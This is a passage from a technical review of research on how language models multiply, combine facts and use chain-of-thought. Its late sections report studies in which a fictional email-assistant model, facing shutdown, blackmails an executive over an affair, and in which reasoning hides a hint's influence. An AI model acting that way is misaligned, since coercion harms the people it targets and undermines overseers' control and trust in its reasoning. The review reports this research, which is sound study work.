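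The follow-up also directly compares adding layers with writing out steps. A one-layer network that first wrote out the product for each digit of the multiplier got 80.2% of the five-digit products right, almost the same as a twelve-layer network that wrote no steps. When the one-layer network also wrote the final answer starting from the lowest digit, it got 99.6% right.

Networks can also fail to learn multiplication because too few of their training examples include written steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) varied the share of multiplication examples that contained the full school method. When all the examples contained it, networks soon learned to multiply by writing long answers. When only 10% or 25% contained it, accuracy stayed near zero until reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. Reinforcement learning probably made the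 networks write the steps more often rather than teaching them to multiply directly.

### Whether distant digits are the real difficulty

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance between digits in multiplication comes from writing them in a row and processing them in a fixed number of steps. Wei rejects the explanation that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits.

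Wei instead lays out two binary numbers, a and b, on a grid with a_i·b_j in row i, column j. At each step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up and any carry passes to the next cell. Each cell needs information only from its neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then correctly multiplied all the randomly chosen test pairs, which had numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

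This shows that multiplication is a simple procedure when a system can take as many steps as it needs. At 4,096 bits, the network applied its rule 4,106 times, so its computation is more like a long chain of thought than a single forward pass. The grid also contains the partial products from the start, and training supplied the correct state after each step. Wei's result therefore does not explain why a network with two or twelve layers gets stuck in ordinary training. Wei accepts that the dependence on distant digits is real for a transformer that reads a row of digits, and both accounts agree that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length.

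Wei's result does point to a limit of the other successes, which all concern numbers of the length used in training. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains why longer numbers are difficult. Addition follows the same rule in every column, so a network that encodes the distances between digits can apply the rule to new columns. In multiplication, the number of partial products varies from column to column, and longer numbers have columns with more of them than the network had to add in training. A network that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly may therefore have learned a procedure that works only for four digits.

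### Large models without written steps

Small language models still make many mistakes when they multiply directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Nearly half the problems involved two two-digit numbers, and none was larger than three digits by four. Each prompt contained only the two factors and an equals sign. Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0% right, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, the best of the five, got 60.8%. Accuracy generally fell on problems with more carries.

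Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed clear patterns. Its wrong answers differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits, respectively, were off by one, as expected if the model estimates the size of the product well but gets a carry wrong. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% by chance.

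The tens-column result would fit a digit code with a separate term for even and odd, like the one in the two-layer network. But Bolton and colleagues didn't examine any internal vectors. The effect was also much weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it may have more to do with Qwen than with how language models multiply in general.

Larger models have improved a great deal. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 got 4% of products of four-digit numbers right without written steps and 77% with them. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 newer models 1,000 such problems each, with ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K2.5 92.0%. Six others scored between 61% and 77%, while GLM-5, GPT-5.2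 and GLM-4.7 scored between 31% and 43%.

Some of these scores may be too high. Baherwani and colleagues could not prefill the replies of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they discarded any reply in which the model reasoned first. If models reason more often on harder products, the remaining products are easier than average. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. The second figure is more reliable because the researchers controlled that run. Without solved examples, the model scored 0% on the same machines.

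Extra positions in the prompt also helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 81.8% when the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. When Qwen3-235B had no solved examples, filler still helped it after the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions could not have contained anything about the factors, so stored partial products can't explain this gain, though Claude Opus 4.5 may store them at its filler positions, as the two-layer network does at the positions of its digits.

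Even with these reservations, several large models can now multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. They write the leading digit first, the order that needed more layers in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Earlier large models therefore probably failed at four-digit products because of their training, as the two-layer network did. Their developers don't publish enough about the training data to show what changed, and good scores alone don't show whether the newer models use a similar mechanism.

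Models still depend on written steps to multiply longer numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* states that then-current models cannot multiply five-digit numbers without chain of thought, but it gives no scores and did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning did very poorly on multiplication, and that models with reasoning used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

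A lack of layers probably doesn't explain the five-digit failure. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached 95% on five-digit products after ICoT training, and the 12-layer network of Qiu and colleagues reached 79.1% even with the leading digit first. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. A more likely reason is that ordinary training does little to make a large model learn a direct method for numbers of this length, especially if the model can write out the steps instead.

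## Two-hop recall: looking up two facts in one pass

A network can learn a procedure for multiplication and apply it to new numbers, but it can't derive the name of John Lennon's wife this way. It has to look up that fact in the weights of particular layers. Two-hop recall can fail even when a network has plenty of layers and has learned both facts, because the layers that hold the second fact may run before the network has found the bridge entity.

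### The ordering problem

Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" in one pass, the network has to combine the song's title with "performer" to retrieve a vector that represents Lennon, then combine that vector with "spouse" to retrieve Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues point out that this works only if the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second.

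Adding layers helps only if they also store the second fact. The theorem about composing two lists in a prompt concerns a different obstacle, the limit on how much information a single attention layer can move.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the failure a measure, the *compositionality gap*:

gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly with both facts known / all two-hop questions with both facts known

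A fact counts as known if the model correctly answers a question about that fact alone, so a gap can't come from the model not knowing the facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this test to sort real-world questions for two open-weight models, GPT-J-6B from 2021 and Llama 3 8B from 2024. Some of the questions chain three or four facts. The paper's counts imply these gaps.

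| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

The true gaps may be larger, because a model can answer some of these questions by a shortcut.

### Early evidence for a late bridge

Much of the early support for the ordering account comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). According to Balesni and colleagues, it found that models often retrieve the bridge entity but that later layers then fail to use it. Biran and colleagues also tried *back-patching*, which takes a vector from a deep layer, inserts it at a shallower one and continues the pass from there. This can make the bridge entity available to the layers that hold the second fact. Back-patching improved accuracy on multi-hop questions, as one would expect if the model had retrieved the bridge entity too late.

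Another early study, *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), showed that a small transformer can learn to combine two facts. The researchers kept training it on artificial facts long after it had memorised the training answers, and it eventually answered new combinations correctly, a delayed generalisation called *grokking*. However, it couldn't combine facts that hadn't appeared in the two-hop training questions.

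Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, where Texas is the bridge entity and Austin the answer. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal components influence each other and the output. The graphs showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. So a correct answer can come from two lookups and a learned association at the same time.

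### An experiment with invented facts

Nobody outside the company can check all of a commercial model's training data, so a correct answer to a real question rarely shows whether the model combined two facts or had seen the answer in training. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts by *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of a finished model on new text.

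For 450 triplets, the training text contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without a written step, to give the models practice in combining facts without writing the step. For the other 243 triplets, the text contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased each question in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

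All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write the spouse's name first. Without that step, all four scored no better than chance, even with 20 solved examples in the prompt. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the probabilities of the correct city and a city taken from another question, and found almost no difference.

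The researchers then tested the ordering explanation by controlling where Llama stored the facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice. The model's error on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Balesni and colleagues also argue that the order of the layers alone couldn't explain such a complete failure. If facts were stored in random layers, the first would come before the second about half of the time, so accuracy should be around 50% or higher. That estimate seems too high for this experiment. All the marriages had one form and all the birthplaces another, so each kind of fact may have been stored in the same few layers every time, and the order could have been wrong for every triplet. The layer-by-layer training is better evidence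 that order isn't the whole explanation.

Another intervention tried to make the bridge entity appear early. The researchers chose layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers and the last token of the words that describe the bridge entity, and added a term to the training loss:

total loss = next-token loss + c × bridge loss

One version of the bridge loss measured how badly the logit lens predicted the spouse's name from the vector at that point. The other rewarded similarity between this vector and the name's input embedding. The best value of c was 0.01 for the first version and 0.1 for the second, but neither version raised accuracy when the model answered without written steps.

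This result is only weak evidence about what happens when a network does find the bridge entity in time. The bridge loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions, so Llama had apparently memorised the name to produce for each training question. A comparable auxiliary loss taught a two-layer network to multiply, but column totals follow one rule for all numbers, whereas each invented marriage is a separate fact. Balesni and colleagues add that their loss did nothing to make later layers use the bridge entity.

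### Facts that the same models can combine

Llama did better than chance when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document. Adding sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still gave the correct answers slightly more probability than random ones.

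Balesni and colleagues count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but their own explanation gives reason to doubt that. They suggest that a shared document lets the network predict the city directly from the person. If so, the network may link Russ to Showing without retrieving Hay, like the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The model also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the two facts in random order among facts about ten other couples. Attention can then fetch both facts from the prompt, so neither has to come from an MLP in the right layer.

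The clearest success combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text outside the experiment could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer.

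Balesni and colleagues built 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of two-hop question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, or about three in ten of those it could have been expected to answer given the real facts it knew. Accuracy varied considerably with the kind of entity.

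The paper concludes that models can combine two separately learned facts if one comes from their original training. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the invented fact always came first in the chain and the real one second.

### False successes and false failures

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open-weight models on real facts, using 1,500 questions per model from Biran and colleagues' collection. One question asks for the founder of the record label of The Centurians. They also asked each question without the starting entity or the first relation, and excluded the question if the model still answered correctly. A model that names the right founder without being told the band must be guessing, perhaps because one founder is much more famous than the others.

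This check can't detect a memorised pair. If a web page mentions The Centurians and the founder together, a model can learn the association without using the label, and it will still fail when the band's name is missing. The test by Yang, Kassner and colleagues is stricter because it excludes such pairs. Balesni and colleagues conclude from that work that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success without written steps. They also warn that the exact share is uncertain because filtering a whole training corpus is so difficult.

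Invented facts remove this problem but can make models look less capable than they are. Lennon appears in a vast number of texts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject. Hay was the answer to one fact and the subject of another, and at most one two-hop question in training involved her. Overall, the training text contained about one two-hop fact for every three single facts. Wang and colleagues found that this ratio strongly affected whether a small transformer learned to combine facts or just memorised the combinations.

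Fine-tuning may also store facts differently than a model's original training does. Balesni and colleagues doubt that the difference is large, since the reversal curse occurs in both cases. Their result with Nadia and Scala is another reason for doubt, because models could use the same kind of invented fact in one experiment but not in another. They found this surprising and could not explain it.

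### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a network looks up two facts in order, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction with questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. They used *Patchscopes*, a method that inserts an internal vector into another prompt so that the model continues the text with a description of what the vector represents. Their prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, whose vector they replace with the one they want to examine.

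They recorded the first layer at which each entity appeared in this text. The table gives the average layer for the first bridge entity, read at the question's subject, and for the final answer, read at the end of the question. The last column gives the percentage of Llama 3 questions in which the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity.

| Facts in the chain | GPT-J: bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: bridge | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer first (%) |
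|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8 |

Liu and colleagues use the term *layer-order inversion* for cases where the answer appears in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. On average, this happens only in Llama 3's four-fact chains. But the answer came first in more than a third of the 258 two-hop questions for which the researchers could decode both entities, so the paper's statement that inversion doesn't occur in two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

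They explain these results by proposing that early MLPs retrieve many related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. On this view, a model fails because it retrieves too little about the later entities or doesn't select the answer strongly enough. Back-patching would then work by strengthening the early retrieval of the answer, even if the model hadn't identified the bridge entity too late. The improvement Biran and colleagues found fits either account.

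Liu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from early layers often produce noisy text, which may name a common country or city by chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. In Llama 3's four-fact chains, the answer still appeared before the bridge entity, but the size of the gap depended on how they applied the filter. The average layers were 5.10 for the answer and 5.88 for the bridge entity when they filtered each question separately, and 5.76 and 5.93 when they filtered all the outputs together. Even this filter may keep some chance matches, because a text about a country can resemble a question about its capital.

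The analysis also includes questions that models might answer from memory. If a model directly associates a question's subject with its answer, as with Dallas and Austin, the answer would appear early. Liu and colleagues accept that models use such shortcuts, which they describe as the direct use of an early signal for the answer. The inversion may therefore show how models guess or remember answers rather than how they combine facts.

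To test whether the early signal matters, the researchers replaced individual vectors with vectors from a run in which they had added noise to the question's subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question lowered the correct answer's probability more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3, disturbing the subject had a much larger effect. So the early signal seems less important in Llama 3, the stronger model, even though that is where the answer appeared first on average in four-fact chains. These findings are evidence against a strict sequence of lookups in every question, but models may still look up facts in sequence for many two-hop questions.

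### The wrong layers and the wrong form

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* removes the risk of memorised associations by training a network from scratch on meaningless codes. The researchers created 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 randomly chosen facts, 40,000 in total. An eight-layer transformer learned all of them as single facts. It also learned 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% never appeared in a two-hop training question.

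The test questions combined the two groups of facts in all four ways. The table also gives the accuracy of a *looped* network, which runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Seen only as a single fact | Used in two-hop training | Improved late in training | 97% |
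| Used in two-hop training | Seen only as a single fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only as a single fact | Seen only as a single fact | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. The logit lens showed that the network had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and the answer became more probable in later layers. To check that the network used the bridge entity, the researchers replaced its vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually led to a wrong answer. Later, the network increasingly gave the right one, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. In this network, at least, the answer depended on the bridge entity.

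For a single fact, the network had found the answer by layer 5. The researchers showed this by fitting a linear map from the vector at layer 5 to the vector at the last layer. The map was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions. When the network learned a single fact, the upper layers therefore only had to convert the answer into an output and did not need to store the fact.

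This is a version of the ordering problem. The first five layers store every individual fact, but a two-hop question needs the second fact after layer 5, and only two-hop training puts it there. The researchers then trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as pairs of internal vectors instead of tokens, without using any two-hop questions. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially.

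That success is hard to reconcile with the failure of Balesni and colleagues, who had also placed the second fact in later layers. The difference may lie in the form of the input. Llama learned Hay's birthplace from text that contained the name "Hay", so its later layers learned to respond to the earlier layers' representation of that token. In a two-hop question, they instead receive a vector that the network has retrieved in order to output "Hay". Balesni and colleagues suspected that a vector suited to producing a name might be unsuitable for looking up a fact about that person. Training the later layers on internal vectors puts the fact in the right layers and teaches them to look it up from the kind of vector they will receive.

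A looped network can correct both problems at once. Its second run uses the same weights as the first, so every stored fact is available again after the network has found the bridge entity. Sharing the weights also tends to make the network represent an entity the same way in both runs. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1 was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. A written step has a similar effect because it supplies "John Lennon" as ordinary text, the form in which the model learned most of its facts about him.

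The four-way test may also explain the surprising success with Nadia and Scala. The invented fact came first, and Scala had probably appeared in many indirect questions and descriptions in the model's original training data, so this case matches the second row of the table. Two invented facts match the last row, where the ordinary network failed. If this explanation is right, the model should also fail when a real fact is followed by an invented one. Researchers could test this by teaching Llama an invented favourite city for Martin Odersky and then asking for the favourite city of Scala's creator.

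*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* calls its explanation complete, which is too strong for language models in general. Its main network is tiny and received about seven two-hop questions for every fact it was meant to combine, far more than ordinary text is likely to supply. Looped networks trained on natural-language questions did worse than those trained on codes, scoring between 62% and 79% when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. These networks also ran their layers twice throughout training, so the result doesn't show that looping an already trained model would help.

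### How far recent models have narrowed the gap

Newer models combine two remembered facts much more often than older ones, even on questions designed to rule out memorised answers. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* right without written steps. The table shows the percentages for two later models, with and without the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler.

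| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four hops. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 4 did better on these questions than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Filler adds no serial depth, so the network must already have had enough layers, and the facts in a usable place, to answer the questions that Opus 4 got right only with filler. Filler may have helped by giving the model more positions at which to attempt a lookup. The ordering account can't explain why the model failed on those questions without filler, unless filler changes where or when the network retrieves the bridge entity.

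A model may fail these questions because it doesn't know one of the facts, such as who was Miss America in a given year, so these scores aren't compositionality gaps. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed especially prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because of the unusual method needed to stop it from reasoning. Opus 4 may have improved because models combine familiar facts more easily, or only because it knew more of the facts.

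Tests with the facts in the prompt separate the two possibilities better. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of all possible answers for each hop, so that it could find each answer by matching text. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It can therefore follow a chain of several steps in one pass. Its main difficulty is retrieving facts from its weights in the right order, as expected from the ordering account.

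Questions that ask for the sum of two facts also show the importance of sequence. A model can retrieve both facts in parallel, since neither depends on the other, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right, slightly more than Opus 4.5 at its best. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. For example, Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube is 82, the atomic number of lead. Opus 4.5 answered 7.3% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 36.0%. The extra lookup is easy on its own, but the model can't begin it until it has the sum.

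GPT-6 Astra's success with the question about Belgrade's airport suggests that models are getting better at two-hop recall in a single pass, although its accuracy fell when the question required another lookup.

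## Whether the written steps do the work

Writing an intermediate result, such as "John Lennon" in the *Imagine* question, a partial product or a running count of r's, helps only if the network uses it when it produces the answer. Higher accuracy with a chain of thought doesn't show which steps the answer depends on, or whether it depends on their content. Researchers test this by removing, altering or regenerating parts of the text and checking whether the answer changes.

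### Load-bearing, faithful and useful steps

These tests show which steps the answer depends on. A step can be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reports the computation the network carried out, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model works out 7 × 6 = 42 in its layers and writes the result down. If an experimenter changes the 42 to 52 and the model still gives the right product, the original step was faithful, but the answer didn't depend on it.

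A chain of thought can also influence the answer while leaving out what shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model MMLU questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

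A step may also be merely *useful*, meaning that the extra tokens raise accuracy regardless of their content. For example, filler numbers helped Claude Opus 4.5 multiply. An experimenter can test for this by replacing the steps with filler of the same length. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the steps didn't matter.

Editing the text can't establish that a step is faithful, because that requires comparing the step with the computation inside the network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* makes this kind of comparison by tracing circuits. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) cite that paper as evidence that a model can reach a correct answer despite incorrect intermediate steps. In such cases, the written steps can't be the computation that produced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes circuit tracing as more conclusive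 than behavioural tests, but notes that it is very labour-intensive and has covered only individual examples.

### Forcing an early answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that remove steps from a model's written reasoning or make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing text.

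Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a version of the early-answer test in *Thought Anchors*. They interrupted a chain of thought after each sentence, added the opening words of a final answer and had the model complete that answer 100 times. They counted a sentence as important if the answers before and after it differed a lot. Sentences with calculations were the most important by this measure.

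The test understates how much plans contribute. Suppose a model writes that it will multiply 3847 by each digit of 2916 in turn. If an experimenter stops it there, it has no partial products yet and will probably answer wrongly. The plan then seems to contribute nothing, although all the later steps follow from it.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. Their method works as follows.

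1. Generate a chain of thought and split it into sentences, S_1 to S_M.
2. To test sentence S_i, keep only the text before it and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence, T_i, in place of S_i.
3. Keep the text up to and including S_i and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Discard the continuations from step 2 in which T_i means much the same as S_i.
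5. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The comparison gives the sentence's *counterfactual importance*:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(answer without S_i, where T_i differs in meaning) ‖ p(answer with S_i)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all answers a, and is zero if P and Q are identical. Suppose that with the sentence, 80% of continuations answer 19 and 20% answer 20, and that without it the shares are reversed. With natural logarithms, the sentence's importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83.

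The researchers compare meanings by converting each sentence into a vector with a separate embedding model. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below the median for all pairs in the data. This definition counts half of all pairs as similar, so the filter probably discards some replacements that differ in meaning.

The researchers applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the Qwen model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that contained calculations or recalled facts.

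One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. The early-answer test missed this sentence's effect because the model had not yet done the conversion.

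Calculations with low importance in these results may still affect the answer, because counterfactual importance measures only whether a sentence changes the course of the reasoning. Once the plan is to multiply by each digit in turn, the model will nearly always write 3847 × 6 = 23,082 at some point. Resampling that line usually produces the same calculation, either immediately or after another sentence, so its measured importance is low. The model may still use the written 23,082 when it adds up the partial products.

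In another test, which comes closer to deleting a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence in every layer, then measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where one sentence is more likely to affect another directly. The researchers acknowledge that blocking attention puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

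### Ideas that come back after deletion

If an experimenter deletes a sentence from a model's chain of thought, the model may express the same idea a little later. For example, after losing "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", it may well write "John Lennon recorded *Imagine*" next. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model could have reached it without writing the name.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by deleting an idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence under test and search the continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they cut the text at that point and resample again. The number of rounds an idea survives is its *resilience*. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns:

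importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(answer without S_i, where no later sentence resembles S_i) ‖ p(answer with S_i)]

They tested this on a scenario in which a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

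Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive, had the lowest resilience of any sentence type. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat mattered more. With the simpler measure of importance, all sentence types had seemed about equally influential. Macar and colleagues caution that these tests concern only the written statements. Something like self-preservation could still affect a model without appearing in its text.

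The method has a drawback for the three tasks. A model that can recall who performed *Imagine* will mention Lennon in nearly every continuation. The few continuations that never mention him may be those in which the model recalled the wrong singer or gave up, so they wouldn't reliably show what happens when a competent model doesn't write the name.

### Handwritten edits

Many experiments edit the model's reasoning by inserting text that the experimenters wrote or substituting it for the model's own. Macar and colleagues call an edit *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning.

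In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other chains had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences sampled from the model at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. In slides on this work, the researchers explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the chain of thought hardly matters.

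Their results on maths problems complicate this. The table shows how often the model simply carried on as before after an insertion.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail (%) | Whistleblowing (%) | Maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Sampled from the model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In maths, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. This result is encouraging for tests on multiplication and counting, where handwritten edits are hard to avoid. A capable model almost never writes a wrong partial product by itself, so there may be no on-policy sample of the error to test.

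### Easy tasks and hard tasks

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests on a large scale when models follow handwritten errors in their reasoning. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In one example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" became "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

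The three test sets were GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often each model was right before any edit and how often it was wrong after one.

| Model | Test set | Correct before edits (%) | Wrong after an edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 |
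| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, the answer depended more on the written steps as tasks got harder. The paper concludes that the answer depends on the chain of thought in hard tasks but not in easy ones, where "hard" means hard for that particular model.

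The test sets differ in other ways too, and in the original experiment only GSM8K received changes to numbers and operators. The researchers therefore altered numbers in a BIG-Bench Hard task on multistep arithmetic, doubling them and adding three. Gemma then answered wrongly 64.5% of the time, which the paper describes as a sixteenfold rise from GSM8K's 3.9%. But the GSM8K figure mostly reflects swapped operators, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The same change to numbers in GSM8K led to wrong answers 8.6% of the time, which makes the rise about 7.5-fold. The size of the error made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding just 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time.

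A regression on all 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit made a large difference on multistep arithmetic, the task closest to multiplication. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with only 18.6% for edits in words, such as a confident claim that some other answer was correct. In arithmetic, an edit's effect evidently depends heavily on whether it changes a number that the model needs for its next calculation.

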